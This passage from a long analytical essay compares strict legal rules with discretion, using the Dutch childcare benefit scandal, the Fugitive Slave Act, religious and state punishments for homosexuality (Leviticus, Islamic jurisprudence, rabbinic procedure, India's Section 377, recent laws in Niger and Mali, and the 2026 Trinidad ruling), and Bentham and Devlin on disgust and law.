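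Parliament had never ordered the tax office to reclaim the whole allowance from parents who hadn't paid their contribution. In 2009, while investigating childcare agencies it suspected of fraud, the office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, what to do about these parents. He recommended a lower allowance and an individual assessment of each family. He thought the all-or-nothing reading of the law was only "arguable". The office chose that reading anyway because it saw the parents as fraudsters, and it asked the courts to confirm it instead of consulting politicians.

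The Council of State, which is also the highest administrative court, agreed with the tax office. Under the law, a parent owed the full amount the office reclaimed, and the court concluded that neither officials nor judges could reduce it. It ruled the same way in June 2016, when a mother argued that full repayment was out of proportion to her mistake.

Public anger about fraud made officials even less willing to interpret the rule leniently. In 2013, the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. The case did not involve childcare allowance, but the government promised to be tougher on all benefit fraud. The tax office received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recovered the money every year by cutting incorrect payments. It stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents before investigating them individually.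 Officials spoke of groups in which 80% were guilty and 20% innocent, though they had no figures to support this.

*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the House of Representatives' 2024 report on a second inquiry, found that MPs and journalists had played "a driving role" in making the policy tougher. Anger at fraudsters influenced how officials chose and enforced the rule, so strictness didn't keep emotion out of the system. The rule then prevented pity for individual parents from changing anything.

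On 23 October 2019, the court changed its reading of the provision. One of the families before it faced a demand for €34,566. The judges cited the many similar cases they had seen, as well as reports by the National Ombudsman and a scientific council on how such debts affected people. They ruled that the provision let the tax office decide how much to reclaim, and that the office had to weigh the harm to the family. Some legal scholars found the new reading a little strained, but most welcomed the result.

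Scholars disagree about whether the court would have accepted leniency earlier. The law professor Bert Marseille was sure it would have if the tax office had reduced payments proportionately from the start. Another professor, Sjoerd Zijlstra, thought this improbable. Zijlstra also found that only two authors had criticised these rulings in the legal literature before the reversal, the first in 2018. So for most of the decade, judges heard hardly any objections from other lawyers.

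### The inquiries and the money

The 2020 inquiry concluded that parliament, the government and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The 2024 inquiry examined why and found that the laws no longer distinguished fraud from mistakes. It warned that "it could happen again tomorrow" and recommended giving people a right to personal contact with officials and eventually abolishing the benefits system.

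Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The 2020 inquiry reported that officials had labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent from 2012 to 2019. A random check found that 94% of these labels were unjustified by later standards. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though this figure doesn't show how many would have been removed anyway.

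Recognised victims receive at least €30,000, and those with greater losses can claim more. Nearly all the individual assessments are finished, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a government progress report, but the extra claims are going slowly. In September 2026, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen* (2026) reported that the foundation handling most of them was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027.

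Parents can get an offer within a month through a government website, or tell their story to the foundation and wait about three times as long. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that four in five choose the foundation. They may hope for more money, but many probably also want someone to listen to them after years of form letters.

The scheme has also made the opposite mistake. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie* (2026) cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, that is at least €600 million, which the ministry won't reclaim. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this, and real victims waited longer as a result.

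Some families are still waiting for other kinds of redress. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck, who seem to be the family described above, had both daughters home again. But the government had not begun its promised review of all child removals. In December, the MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about a new judgment in The Hague that held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

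### The officials' best defence

Officials in both countries could say that discretion would have let them act on prejudice as easily as on mercy. If Shaw could free Sims because he hated slavery, a judge who approved of slavery could ignore the rule that freed people whose owners had brought them north. When judges choose which laws to apply, everyone's rights depend on who is judging. The experiments on judges suggest that they favour people they like even when they mean to be fair.

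This argument is strong against lying about the law or quietly ignoring it, but much weaker against the other things Shaw could have done. He could have asked for more time, or set out the doubts he admitted to having and given them some weight. A judge who resolves a real legal doubt in favour of liberty, and publishes his reasons, isn't choosing his own law. The Supreme Court might well have overruled him, as it overruled Wisconsin's court, but it would at least have had to answer his argument.

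The Act also left officials some discretion, but mostly to favor the owner. It let the commissioner decide whether the owner's proof was good enough, paid him more if he accepted it, and barred the prisoner from testifying.

Dutch officials also had discretion in only one direction. They could decide that a parent had acted maliciously, often without a second official checking, but said they had no power to forgive €300. The Dutch data protection authority found that the system for selecting suspicious applications had used nationality in a discriminatory way. This supports the officials' claim that discretion is dangerous, but it also shows that a strict repayment rule didn't protect families from discrimination.

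The tax office also argued in court in 2019 that if parents who overstated their childcare costs had to repay only the excess when caught, they would risk nothing by cheating. The judges accepted that deterrence mattered, but not that it justified reclaiming the entire benefit. A fine for proven fraud would also deter cheats, and the threat of losing €10,000 can't stop parents from misplacing receipts by accident.

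Defenders of rules can fairly say that the remedy for the Dutch problem was largely a better rule. A clerk needs only arithmetic, not sympathy, to reduce the allowance in proportion to the unpaid costs. The compensation scheme also suggests that officials anxious to be kind can ignore warnings as readily as those anxious to be tough. But the court adopted the gentler reading only after it learned what the strict one was doing to families.

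### How strictness became cruelty

The Dutch law was meant to help parents and became cruel through its rigidity. A hardship clause would have given officials a lawful way to avoid the worst results, much as exception clauses do in moral theories. But officials who regarded parents as fraudsters might well have left it unused, since the tax office rejected a gentler reading of the law that the State Advocate offered in 2009. A hardship clause could not have repaired the Fugitive Slave Act, because the purpose of that law was to return people to slavery.

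Both systems also cut officials off from the people they were harming. The Act barred alleged fugitives from testifying, and slaves couldn't vote for the Congress that wrote it. Dutch parents could object, but the tax office took far too long to answer and often didn't explain its decisions clearly. Reports to ministers were full of targets and totals. In 2017 a tax office official wrote a memo recommending compensation for one group of parents, but the state secretary responsible never saw it.

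Dividing the work among many officials can make it easier for each of them to keep applying a harmful rule. A clerk can apply it in good conscience if someone else is responsible for judging whether it is right. A judge can leave that responsibility to the legislature, and a minister can leave it to the courts. Each of them may be right about their own duties, but the argument fails when they all rely on it, because then nobody judges the rule.

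In the Dutch case, the tax office chose the strict reading in 2009 and the court approved it. In 2012 the state secretary for finance, Frans Weekers, wanted to ask the parents in one case for no more than their unpaid contributions. After another court ruling, his officials told him that the law no longer allowed this, and he gave way. Changing the law was a matter for the social affairs ministry, whose minister later referred MPs back to the finance ministry for a solution. By then the tax office was treating the strict reading as an order from the courts, although it had chosen that reading itself.

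Putting all this power in one office would have been more dangerous. The Dutch needed someone whose duty was to follow up a complaint until a person who could change the rule answered it. The Ombudsman, journalists and a few persistent MPs did much of that work from outside. Abolitionists did the same for Sims, but the people who could change the Act knew what it did to fugitives, and enough of them wanted to keep it.

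## Religious and state punishments for homosexuality

No legislature can repeal Leviticus the way the US Congress repealed the Fugitive Slave Act in 1864, so believers who find one of its penalties cruel need a way to avoid applying it that their own tradition accepts. Jewish and Muslim jurists found several ways to avoid applying such penalties, some of them more than a thousand years ago. Yet as of late 2026, about a third of countries still punish sex between men, and many also punish sex between women.

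Arguments about punishing homosexuality often confuse religious prohibitions, religious penalties and criminal laws. A religious prohibition makes an act wrong for believers. A religious penalty is what a religious court should do to someone who commits the act. A criminal law lets the state arrest people for it, whatever their beliefs. People can accept one of these without the others. Many Orthodox rabbis accept the prohibition but don't want any court to punish anyone for it. The Anglican Church of Uganda supported that country's harsh 2023 law against homosexuality but objected to its death penalty.

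### What Leviticus prescribes

Leviticus 18:22 forbids a man to lie with a male "as with a woman" and calls this an abomination, but sets no penalty. Leviticus 20:13 repeats the prohibition and adds that both men must be put to death. The same chapter prescribes death for adultery and for cursing one's parents, and hardly anyone who quotes 20:13 today wants to bring those penalties back.

Neither verse mentions women. The rabbis later forbade sex between women too, but Maimonides's twelfth-century code of Jewish law allowed courts to punish the women only by flogging, for disobedience. Scholars disagree about which acts between men the verses forbid and who must obey them. The biblical scholar Saul Olyan argued in 1994 that the Hebrew phrase, literally "the lyings of a woman", refers only to anal intercourse. Jacob Milgrom, who wrote a standard commentary on Leviticus, thought the ban applied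 only to people living in the land of Israel. Most Jewish and Christian readers have understood the ban more broadly.

### What the schools of Islamic law prescribe

The Quran describes God destroying the people of Lot with a rain of stones, and condemns them for approaching men with desire instead of women. It doesn't specify what a court should do to men who behave like them. Verse 4:16 requires punishment for two people who commit an indecency, unless they repent. Some early commentators thought the two were men, but most thought they were a man and a woman, and that a later verse had replaced this one.

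Jurists therefore relied on hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did. In the most important one, he orders that both men be killed when two men have sex. It appears in several respected collections, but not in the two that Sunni Muslims trust most, those of al-Bukhari and Muslim. Medieval critics doubted the reliability of one of the people who passed it on. Others defended it, including the fifteenth-century scholar al-Suyuti. The historian Jonathan Brown published a translation of al-Suyuti's defence in 2017.

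The schools drew very different conclusions:

| School | Penalty for intercourse between men |
|---|---|
| Maliki | Death for both, married or not |
| Shafi'i | Mainly the penalty for illicit sex with a woman: stoning for a married man, lashes and exile for an unmarried one |
| Hanbali | Either death for both or the penalty for illicit sex, since followers reported both views from the founder |
| Hanafi | No fixed penalty according to Abu Hanifa, the founder; his two leading pupils preferred the penalty for illicit sex |
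| Twelver Shia | Death for intercourse, lashes for lesser acts |
| Zahiri (now extinct) | At most ten lashes, and prison, according to Ibn Hazm |

In Islamic law, the punishment for sex between men depends largely on whether the penalty is fixed or discretionary. Muslims believe that God or his prophet set the fixed punishments, so no judge may change them. For other offences, judges and rulers choose the punishment. Abu Hanifa, who taught in eighth-century Iraq, argued that sex between men isn't the illicit sex for which the Quran prescribes a hundred lashes, because it has a different name and can't produce a child whose father is in doubt. His followers added that Muhammad couldn't have fixed a penalty, because his companions disagreed about whether to burn offenders, stone them or throw them from a height.

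Ibn Hazm, in eleventh-century Spain, rejected the hadiths about killing as unreliable. He then applied another hadith, which limits discretionary beatings to ten lashes.

All these jurists accepted the prohibition. Abu Hanifa and Ibn Hazm reached milder penalties by reading the sources more strictly than their opponents did, and their arguments show no sign of sympathy for the men concerned. Formalism can therefore produce leniency, at least where the texts leave a gap. Anyone who calls death "the" Islamic penalty is taking one side in a very old dispute among jurists.

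### How the rabbis made the death penalty almost unusable

The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, says a court should stone a man who lies with a male, but the trial it describes would rarely end in a stoning. Twenty-three judges heard the case, and they could acquit by a majority of one but needed a majority of two to convict. Two witnesses had to have seen the act. The judges reminded them that destroying one life is like destroying a whole world, then questioned them separately. The judges could acquit on the day of the trial but had to wait until the next day to convict.

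The Talmud, which comments on the Mishnah, also discusses a requirement of prior warning. Just before the act, someone had to tell the offender that it was forbidden and punishable by death, and the offender had to reply that he knew this and was going to do it anyway. Two men alone in a house would never meet these conditions, and it seems unlikely that anyone else would.

Some rabbis openly wanted this result. According to the Mishnah, a court is destructive if it executes one person in seven years. Rabbi Eleazar ben Azariah said one in seventy years. Rabbi Tarfon and Rabbi Akiva said that if they had sat on the court, it would never have executed anybody. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel retorted that they would have increased the number of murderers in Israel.

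The rabbis added rules rather than declaring Leviticus wrong or telling judges to go by pity. A judge who freed a man because nobody had warned him was therefore applying the law strictly, much like the American court that freed a slave because an import list said only "Jo". This made the rabbis' mercy hard to attack as weakness. But Shimon ben Gamliel had a point, because the same procedure protected murderers as well as men who had hurt no one.

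The rabbis gave up less through their restraint than it might seem. According to the Talmud, Jewish courts had stopped trying capital cases forty years before Rome destroyed the Temple in 70 CE, so the rabbis were largely designing procedures for trials that no longer took place. They also kept an emergency power to punish outside the ordinary rules. The Talmud tells of a court that stoned a man for riding a horse on the Sabbath, although he didn't deserve it, because "the hour required it".

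### Doubt and the fixed punishments

Muslim jurists also used rules of evidence. The Quran requires four witnesses to an accusation of illicit sex and prescribes eighty lashes for an accuser who can't produce them. Jurists generally insisted that the four be men who had seen the penetration itself, and the schools that treated sex between men as illicit sex applied the same rule to it. If only three witnesses came forward, they risked a flogging. A man who confessed could take back his confession at any time before the punishment.

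Under a maxim of Islamic law, judges were to withhold fixed punishments in cases of doubt. In *Doubt in Islamic Law* (2015), the legal historian Intisar Rabb argues that early judges followed the maxim in practice before jurists began citing it as a saying of Muhammad. Jurists came to count doubts about the law as well as the facts. If respected scholars disagreed about whether an act deserved a fixed punishment, a judge could decline to impose it for that reason. According to a related hadith, it is better for a leader to err in pardoning than in punishing.

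Ibn Hazm rejected the maxim because he thought judges had no authority to set aside God's penalties when they felt unsure. This is the usual defence of strict rules, yet he supported the lightest penalty in the table. His positions were consistent, because he wanted judges to apply exactly what the reliable texts prescribed.

### Where the narrowing failed

A penalty that jurists have made unusable is still in the text, and a ruler who ignores their procedures can revive it. Christian states revived the penalty in Leviticus. In 1641 the colony of Massachusetts copied Leviticus 20:13 almost word for word into its list of capital crimes and cited the verse. It required two or three witnesses, or equivalent evidence, but no prior warning. England had made "buggery" a hanging offence in 1533, under Henry VIII, and hanged two men for it as late as 1835.

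The Islamic maxim that doubt averts punishment applied only to fixed punishments. Judges and rulers could generally impose discretionary ones on weaker evidence. So when Abu Hanifa moved sex between men into the discretionary category, he made the penalty lighter but also easier to impose. Some later Hanafis allowed rulers to execute repeat offenders.

Modern states have revived the fixed penalties without the restraint that went with them. Iran's penal code prescribes death for some sex between men and has rules about witnesses, but it also lets a judge convict without four eyewitnesses, on the "knowledge of the judge", which can come from circumstantial evidence. Pakistan has both an Islamic ordinance of 1979 that makes sex outside marriage punishable by death and a British code of 1860 under which sex "against the order of nature" can bring life imprisonment, according to the Death Penalty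 Information Center's *Lgbtq+ People*. A prosecutor who can't satisfy the Islamic rules of evidence can use the British code, which doesn't contain them.

### Keeping the prohibition and rejecting the punishment

Many believers think homosexual acts are sinful but that nobody should punish them. In a January 2023 interview with the Associated Press, Pope Francis said that being homosexual isn't a crime. He imagined someone replying that it is a sin, and answered, "Fine, but first let's distinguish between a sin and a crime." In 2010, more than a hundred Orthodox rabbis and educators signed a statement that upheld the prohibition on homosexual acts but treated harassing or demeaning gay people as also a violation of Jewish law.

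The legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im makes a Muslim argument against the state enforcing religious rules. In *Islam and the Secular State* (2008), he argues that obeying God has religious value only if a person does it freely. Once a state enacts a religious rule, people are obeying the state and the interpretation its officials prefer. The table of penalties above supports his argument, because a legislator who wanted to enact "Islamic law" would have to choose between penalties as different as death and ten lashes.

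Tariq Ramadan, a Swiss Muslim writer, called in 2005 for a moratorium on stoning, other executions and corporal punishment throughout the Muslim world. He argued that scholars disagreed about the conditions for applying the texts on these penalties, and that in practice the penalties fell on women and the poor. He didn't ask scholars to reject the texts.

Others have reinterpreted the prohibition itself. In 2006 the law committee of Conservative Judaism, a movement between Orthodoxy and Reform, approved an opinion that kept the biblical ban on anal intercourse between men but lifted later rabbinic bans on other same-sex intimacy, because these offended human dignity. On the same day it approved an opposing opinion that kept all the bans. Scott Kugle, in *Homosexuality in Islam* (2010), argues that God punished the people of Lot for rape, robbery and violence towards guests. Most Muslim scholars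 reject this reading because the Quran specifically mentions that these people desired men.

Rejecting punishment ends imprisonment and execution, but a gay believer may still have to choose between a partner and a religious community. Defenders can say that adults accept this freely, but that argument is weaker for a fifteen-year-old whose parents, school and friends all belong to the same congregation.

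### Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code

The most influential of the criminal laws was Section 377 of British India's penal code. A commission led by the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay drafted the code in the 1830s. Its members declined to explain their clause on "unnatural" offences because they didn't want to provoke public discussion of "this revolting subject". The colonial legislature passed a revised version in 1860. Section 377 punished anyone who had "carnal intercourse against the order of nature with any man, woman or animal". The maximum sentence was transportation for life, later changed to life imprisonment. This was milder than English law, which kept the death penalty until 1861.

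The wording left judges to decide what the order of nature was. In *Khanu v Emperor* (1925), a court in Sindh reasoned that the natural purpose of intercourse is to conceive children and concluded that oral sex was a crime. Later courts extended the section to other acts, though its text stayed the same for over a century.

In an earlier case, a rule protected someone from a judge's disgust. In 1884 the police in Moradabad arrested a person named Khairati for singing in women's clothes, and the trial court concluded from a medical examination that Khairati was a "habitual sodomite". The appeal judge thought it praiseworthy to suppress such "disgusting practices". But the prosecution couldn't name a time, a place or a partner, so he overturned the conviction. A judge who went by feeling would probably have upheld it.

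India kept section 377 after independence in 1947. The Delhi High Court ruled in 2009 that it could not apply to consenting adults in private. The national government didn't appeal, but an astrologer and several Christian, Muslim and Hindu groups did. In 2013 the Supreme Court restored the section. Two of its judges noted fewer than 200 prosecutions in reported cases over 150 years, and described gay people as a "minuscule fraction" of the population.

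In 2018 five judges of the same court unanimously overruled that decision in *Navtej Singh Johar v Union of India*. They held that the section violated the rights to equality, privacy and dignity when the state applied it to consenting adults, and that a majority's moral views couldn't justify it. One judge, Indu Malhotra, wrote that history owed gay people and their families an apology. The section remained in force for sex without consent and for acts with children or animals. Parliament replaced the penal code in 2024 and left the section out, so India's main criminal code no longer had a sexual offence that clearly covered the rape of a man.

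### British rule and the present map

British officials reused the Indian Penal Code in other colonies. Alok Gupta's *This Alien Legacy* (2008), a history written for Human Rights Watch, traces versions of its section 377 to Singapore, Malaysia, Burma and Ceylon, and shows how a related code from Queensland spread through British Africa. France had decriminalised sodomy in 1791, and according to the Human Dignity Trust's *A history of criminalisation*, French codes did not have the same lasting effect.

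The political scientists Enze Han and Joseph O'Mahoney tested the connection in 2014 with data on 185 countries. Former British colonies were much more likely than other countries, including former colonies of other European powers, to have a law against homosexual acts. But Han and O'Mahoney didn't find that former British colonies were slower than other countries to repeal such laws. The simple explanation that Britain introduced these laws in many places that might not otherwise have had them fits these results better than the idea that British rule left societies permanently hostile to gay people.

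Outright International's *Global Map*, last updated in January 2026, attributes a colonial origin or influence to the laws of 48 of the 65 countries it lists. "Influence" is a loose word, and a correlation can't show what each country would have done without the British. Still, Israel's ban came from the British authorities in Palestine, not directly from Leviticus, and the Israeli parliament repealed it in 1988.

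Colonial history explains much less about the newest laws. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all former French colonies, inherited no explicit ban, and their present governments chose to introduce one.

### How many countries punish it

In a May 2026 map in *Pride Month*, ILGA World, an international federation of LGBTI organisations, counts 65 UN member states that criminalise consensual same-sex acts. Burkina Faso and Trinidad and Tobago had recently joined the list, the first net increase in almost a decade.

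Niger introduced its ban in June. That month, Stewart (2026) reported the news site Erasing 76 Crimes' total as 66 in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 66 nations*. After a court ruled against Trinidad's ban in November, Stewart (2026) lowered the total to 65 in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90*. The two figures therefore differ mostly because they were counted on different dates. Adding Niger to ILGA World's figure and subtracting Trinidad also gives 65.

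Two lists of countries that criminalize homosexuality can reach the same total with different countries on them. Erasing 76 Crimes includes Indonesia, although its map showed such laws in only some regions. ILGA World left Indonesia's provinces out of its 2019 total and mentioned them separately, along with Gaza and the Cook Islands, neither of which is a UN member. Compilers also have to decide whether to count countries that punish gay people under other laws, such as those on indecency. ILGA World included two of these in its March 2023 total of 64. Dates vary too. Stewart puts Mali's ban in 2025, but it took effect in December 2024.

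According to Stewart, more than 90 countries had laws against homosexuality at the start of the 2000s, and the number had fallen to 63 before the recent reversals.

### Where the penalty can be death

In March 2023, ILGA World listed six UN member states whose laws prescribe death for consensual same-sex acts: Brunei, Iran, Mauritania, Nigeria (only in twelve northern states), Saudi Arabia and Yemen. The law was unclear in five others: Afghanistan, Pakistan, Qatar, Somalia and the United Arab Emirates. Uganda, a mostly Christian country, introduced the death penalty for some same-sex acts later that year, according to MambaOnline's *Global LGBTI Equality*. That would explain why OUTinPerth later gave ILGA World's figure as seven.

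These lists also depend on judgment. An Associated Press report from June 2026 names Somalia, Uganda and Mauritania as the African countries where the offence can be punished by death. Its list includes one of the cases ILGA World considers doubtful and omits Nigeria.

A state with a death penalty in its statutes may not carry it out. Brunei announced a moratorium on executions in 2019, and Mauritania has had one in practice. MambaOnline mentions reports that people in Afghanistan and Yemen have suffered extreme forms of capital punishment. Brunei's moratorium is much better than nothing for people there, but the government can end it without passing a new law.

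### Niger and Mali

Niger's military government brought its new penal code into force on 11 June 2026. The Associated Press' *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality* (2026) quotes a clause that sets five to ten years in prison and a fine for anyone who commits an "unnatural act" or practises "LGBTQIA+" acts. The clause spells out each letter, including "Asexual", but it is unclear what act by an asexual person would be an offence. People who officiate at, witness or organise a same-sex marriage face the same penalty. Ogunsemore's *Niger criminalises same-sex relations, violaters risk lengthy jail terms* (2026) reports a maximum of 20 years for certain offences.

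In Mali, the first known convictions came on 26 October 2026, when a court in Bamako sentenced two men to a year in prison, with six months to be served, for "unnatural acts". The law, which an unelected parliament passed by 131 votes to one, carries a maximum sentence of seven years. According to *Mali* (Ellerton, 2026), prosecutors first charged the men with distributing pornographic videos, then accused them of violating "national values, customs and traditions". A lawyer for the state told the court that the men had contributed to the nation's moral decay.

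Two men suspected of being gay had died violently in Bamako earlier that month. Manoël-Florisse (2026) reports in *Mali* that the young men who confessed to killing them blamed the victims, one alleging attempted rape and the other harassment and blackmail. Both cases are still before the courts, and nothing shows that the new law caused the deaths. On 27 November, UN experts expressed deep concern about the prison sentences, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026).

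Most Muslims in both countries follow the Maliki school, whose jurists prescribed death but required four eyewitnesses. The new laws prescribe prison, and the Malian case came from a cybercrime unit. These governments have kept the prohibition but replaced the religious penalty with a lighter one that is far easier to impose. The old maxim about doubt would be little help to a Malian judge who wanted to be lenient, because it applies to fixed punishments and the new law is an ordinary statute.

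### The ruling against Trinidad and Tobago's ban

Trinidad and Tobago became independent in 1962, but its final court of appeal is still the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London. On 10 November 2026 the court ruled unanimously that the country's laws against "buggery" and "serious indecency" could not apply to consenting adults in private. According to Human Rights Watch's *Trinidad and Tobago* (2026), the court had never before ruled on whether such laws were constitutional.

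Jason Jones, a gay man who left the country in 1996 because of violence and discrimination, brought the case in 2017. He won in the High Court in 2018 and lost in the Court of Appeal in March 2025. ABC News' *Top UK appeals court rules gay sex not a crime* (2026) lists his opponents as the government, the Council of Evangelical Churches and the country's largest Hindu organisation. The state hadn't enforced the laws in recent history.

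Jason Jones's main obstacle was the savings clause in Trinidad and Tobago's 1976 constitution, which protects older laws from challenges based on constitutional rights. Under a 1925 act, Britain's colonial administration punished buggery with up to five years in prison and gross indecency between men with up to two, according to the Human Dignity Trust's *Jason Jones v Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago*. Parliament replaced these sections in 1986. The new law also covered other sexual acts, but exempted a man and a woman over 16 who consented in private, according to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council's case page, *The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago and others v Jason Jones* (2026).

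The judges decided that the 1986 sections were new laws, so the savings clause didn't protect them. *Ruling against Trinidad's anti-gay laws sets precedent for others* (Salerno, 2026) explains that the constitution also lets parliament override rights by a three-fifths majority if the law is "reasonably justifiable" in a society that respects individual rights. Parliament had used this procedure, but the court found that the ban wasn't reasonably justifiable. *Highest Appeal Court Strikes Down Trinidad and Tobago's Same-Sex Criminalization Laws* (Outright International, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that forming a deep connection through a loving relationship "is a vital interest for all human beings". The court was still taking submissions on its final order in mid-November.

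In effect, the judges used a standard to defeat a rule. The words "reasonably justifiable" let them consider what the ban did to people like Jones, which the text of the ban did not. Critics can object that judges in London shouldn't settle this for Trinidad. In Global Voices' *As Trinidad & Tobago’s Court of Appeal reverses buggery law ruling* (2025), a local lawyer argued that only parliament can change a law frozen by a savings clause, however draconian the law is. Chief Justice Shaw would have agreed. But the same constitution gave judges the job of deciding whether parliament's override was justifiable, so they weren't inventing a power to help a sympathetic man.

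Salerno expects the ruling to help challengers in Grenada, Jamaica and St Vincent, which use the same final court. It may help less where parliament has never rewritten the colonial law. Jones won partly because Trinidad had modernised its ban. If Trinidad had left the 1925 text alone, the savings clause might well have protected the ban.

### What makes these rules last

Sacred authority preserves prohibitions much better than the legal penalties for breaking them. In both the Ottoman Empire and Israel, the religious prohibition on sex between men survived without criminal enforcement. The Ottoman Empire, whose sultans claimed to lead the world's Muslims, adopted a French-style penal code in 1858 that did not criminalize private sex between consenting men. Israel repealed its legal ban while many of its citizens still accepted the prohibition in Leviticus.

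Once a ban is law, it remains by default, and repealing it takes a majority willing to vote publicly on the subject. Savings clauses add a legal barrier. Even after a court strikes down a ban, its wording may stay in the statute book. ILGA World reports that Botswana formally removed its colonial provisions more than six years after its courts first struck them down.

Weak enforcement can also help a ban survive. In 2013, India's Supreme Court treated the small number of prosecutions as a reason to leave section 377 in place, though activists had evidence that police used the section to threaten and blackmail people without charging them. Harsh enforcement gives legislators more defendants to pity than weak enforcement does, but it can also frighten people who might have objected to the ban. In Senegal, a wave of arrests and violence followed this year's tougher law, according to ILGA World.

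When people copy rules against homosexuality from elsewhere, they usually leave out the restraints on punishment. Massachusetts adopted the verse from Leviticus without the rabbis' procedure, and colonial officials introduced section 377 in countries whose people had no say in it. Hindu groups in Trinidad and India later defended bans that British Christians had written. The governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, or those of their neighbours, now describe similar laws as a defence of their own traditions, and each new ban gives other governments an example to follow.

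## Whether feelings made these rules or the rules made the feelings

Laws against homosexuality are an obvious example of cruel rules, because they let officials imprison people who have hurt nobody. Many of the people who wrote those laws found the acts disgusting. If their disgust produced the laws, the laws count against deciding by feeling as much as against deciding by rule. Defenders of sentiment would have a stronger case if people instead learned their disgust from the laws and scriptures they grew up with.

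### Bentham looks for a victim

Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who founded utilitarianism, spent years looking for a good reason to punish sex between men. He wrote up his findings in about 1785, when such sex was still a hanging offence in England, but never published them. They came out in 1978 as *Offences Against One's Self*. Sverdlik (2024) writes in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780* that Bentham knew readers might accuse him of being homosexual himself. England hanged fifty men for the offence between 1805 and 1832.

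Bentham begins by asking who gets hurt. Both partners are willing and enjoy the act. If one is unwilling, he says, it is a different offence, a kind of rape. Nobody else has any reason to be afraid, since the act involves only people who choose it.

He then considers the less obvious harms that other writers had alleged. Montesquieu thought sex between men weakened them, but Bentham points out that it was common among Greek and Roman soldiers, who had a reputation for toughness. Voltaire thought it would destroy the human race if everyone did it. Bentham replies that most men who desire men also desire women, and that universal celibacy would end the human race much more surely. If population were a reason to burn men for having sex with each other, he says, "monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire". He takes more seriously the worry that women would lose potential husbands, but thinks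 men would still marry for children, companionship and family alliances.

Bentham can find no harm that would justify the punishment, so he concludes that it had "no other ground than the antipathy" of the people with power to punish. He also argues that legislators who care about harm should deal with the most obviously harmful acts first, yet on his reading of medieval law books, England punished sodomy with death before it punished fraud at all. The navy's rules prescribed death "without mercy" for sodomy, and didn't use those words even for betraying the fleet to the enemy.

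Bentham thinks people easily confuse physical dirtiness with moral wrongness. Someone revolted by the thought of doing something soon wants other people punished for doing it. He compares such an act to eating carrion, a taste that is very odd but does not concern anyone who can get fresh meat.

His historical argument shows that something besides harm influenced the law, but it need not have been disgust. Some legislators believed that these acts were dangerous. In a sixth-century law, the emperor Justinian blamed such acts for famines, earthquakes and plagues, and anyone who thought God had burned Sodom for the same reason might fear for their own city. Such people could have been trying to prevent harm, as Bentham wanted, while badly mistaken about its causes.

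### The principle of sympathy and antipathy

Bentham makes a more general version of the argument in *Of Principles Adverse to That of Utility*, a chapter of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He says that people who follow the "principle of sympathy and antipathy" treat their own approval or disapproval as a sufficient reason for itself, which in sentencing amounts to "punish as you hate".

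Hardly anyone admits to doing this, so Bentham lists the phrases people use instead. One man says his moral sense tells him what is wrong, and another says his common sense does. Others appeal to an eternal Rule of Right or the Law of Nature, then give their own sentiments. Bentham says that if "unnatural" means anything, it means rare, yet people who call an act unnatural often complain that it is too common. He concludes that the word shows only that the speaker is angry. He thinks people who claim to know God's will without relying on scripture likewise attribute their own preferences to God.

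Bentham's attack applies to both sides of the debate between rules and sentiment. Someone who cites an eternal rule may be relying on a feeling without knowing it, though believers in a moral sense at least admit to relying on something like one. Bentham accepts that antipathy often leads people to the right answer, because they tend to hate what hurts them. But he thinks that when it errs, it is more often too severe, since any difference in taste can become a reason to punish. It can also be too lenient, because people don't get angry about harm they can't trace, such as the extra tax they pay because a neighbour has evaded his.

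He advises someone who detests a harmless practice to avoid it and leave other people alone. If that isn't enough, he writes, "it is for you to get the better of your antipathy".

A utilitarian has to count every pain, though, including disgust. Bentham admits that the pain of people disgusted by sodomy counts in favour of punishing it, as does the pleasure they would take in the punishment. He answers that their disgust rests on prejudice, so better arguments could relieve it, and that the men involved already suffer more than enough from public contempt. He also says that if antipathy justified punishment, a Protestant who wanted to burn men for sodomy could not consistently object when Spaniards burned Moors or the Portuguese burned Jews.

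Sverdlik points out that Bentham could hardly cure the public's prejudice with arguments he was afraid to publish. Another problem is that if enough people are disgusted, their total discomfort might outweigh the happiness of a small minority. Bentham's best reply is the comparison with religious persecution, though it works mainly on readers who already think persecution is wrong.

Bentham seems to have felt the disgust himself. He calls sex between men an "abomination" and a "miserable taste", but still argues that the law should leave it alone. So people can feel strong disgust without writing it into law, at least if they are in the habit of asking who gets hurt.

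### Devlin and Hart on public disgust

In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended decriminalising private sex between consenting men, arguing that some private morality is "not the law's business". Devlin (1959), then a serving judge, attacked this argument in *The Enforcement of Morals*, a lecture he gave that March. He seems to have objected less to the recommendation itself, since Lee reports in *Radio, The Listener and The Times* that he supported the reforms.

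Devlin argued that shared ideas about right and wrong hold a society together, and that it will fall apart if people lose them. He concluded that a society may use the law to protect its morality, as it uses the law of treason to protect its government. He thought English law already did this. A killer can't escape a murder charge by showing that the victim agreed to die, so Devlin reasoned that the law must protect a moral principle, the sanctity of life, as well as the person.

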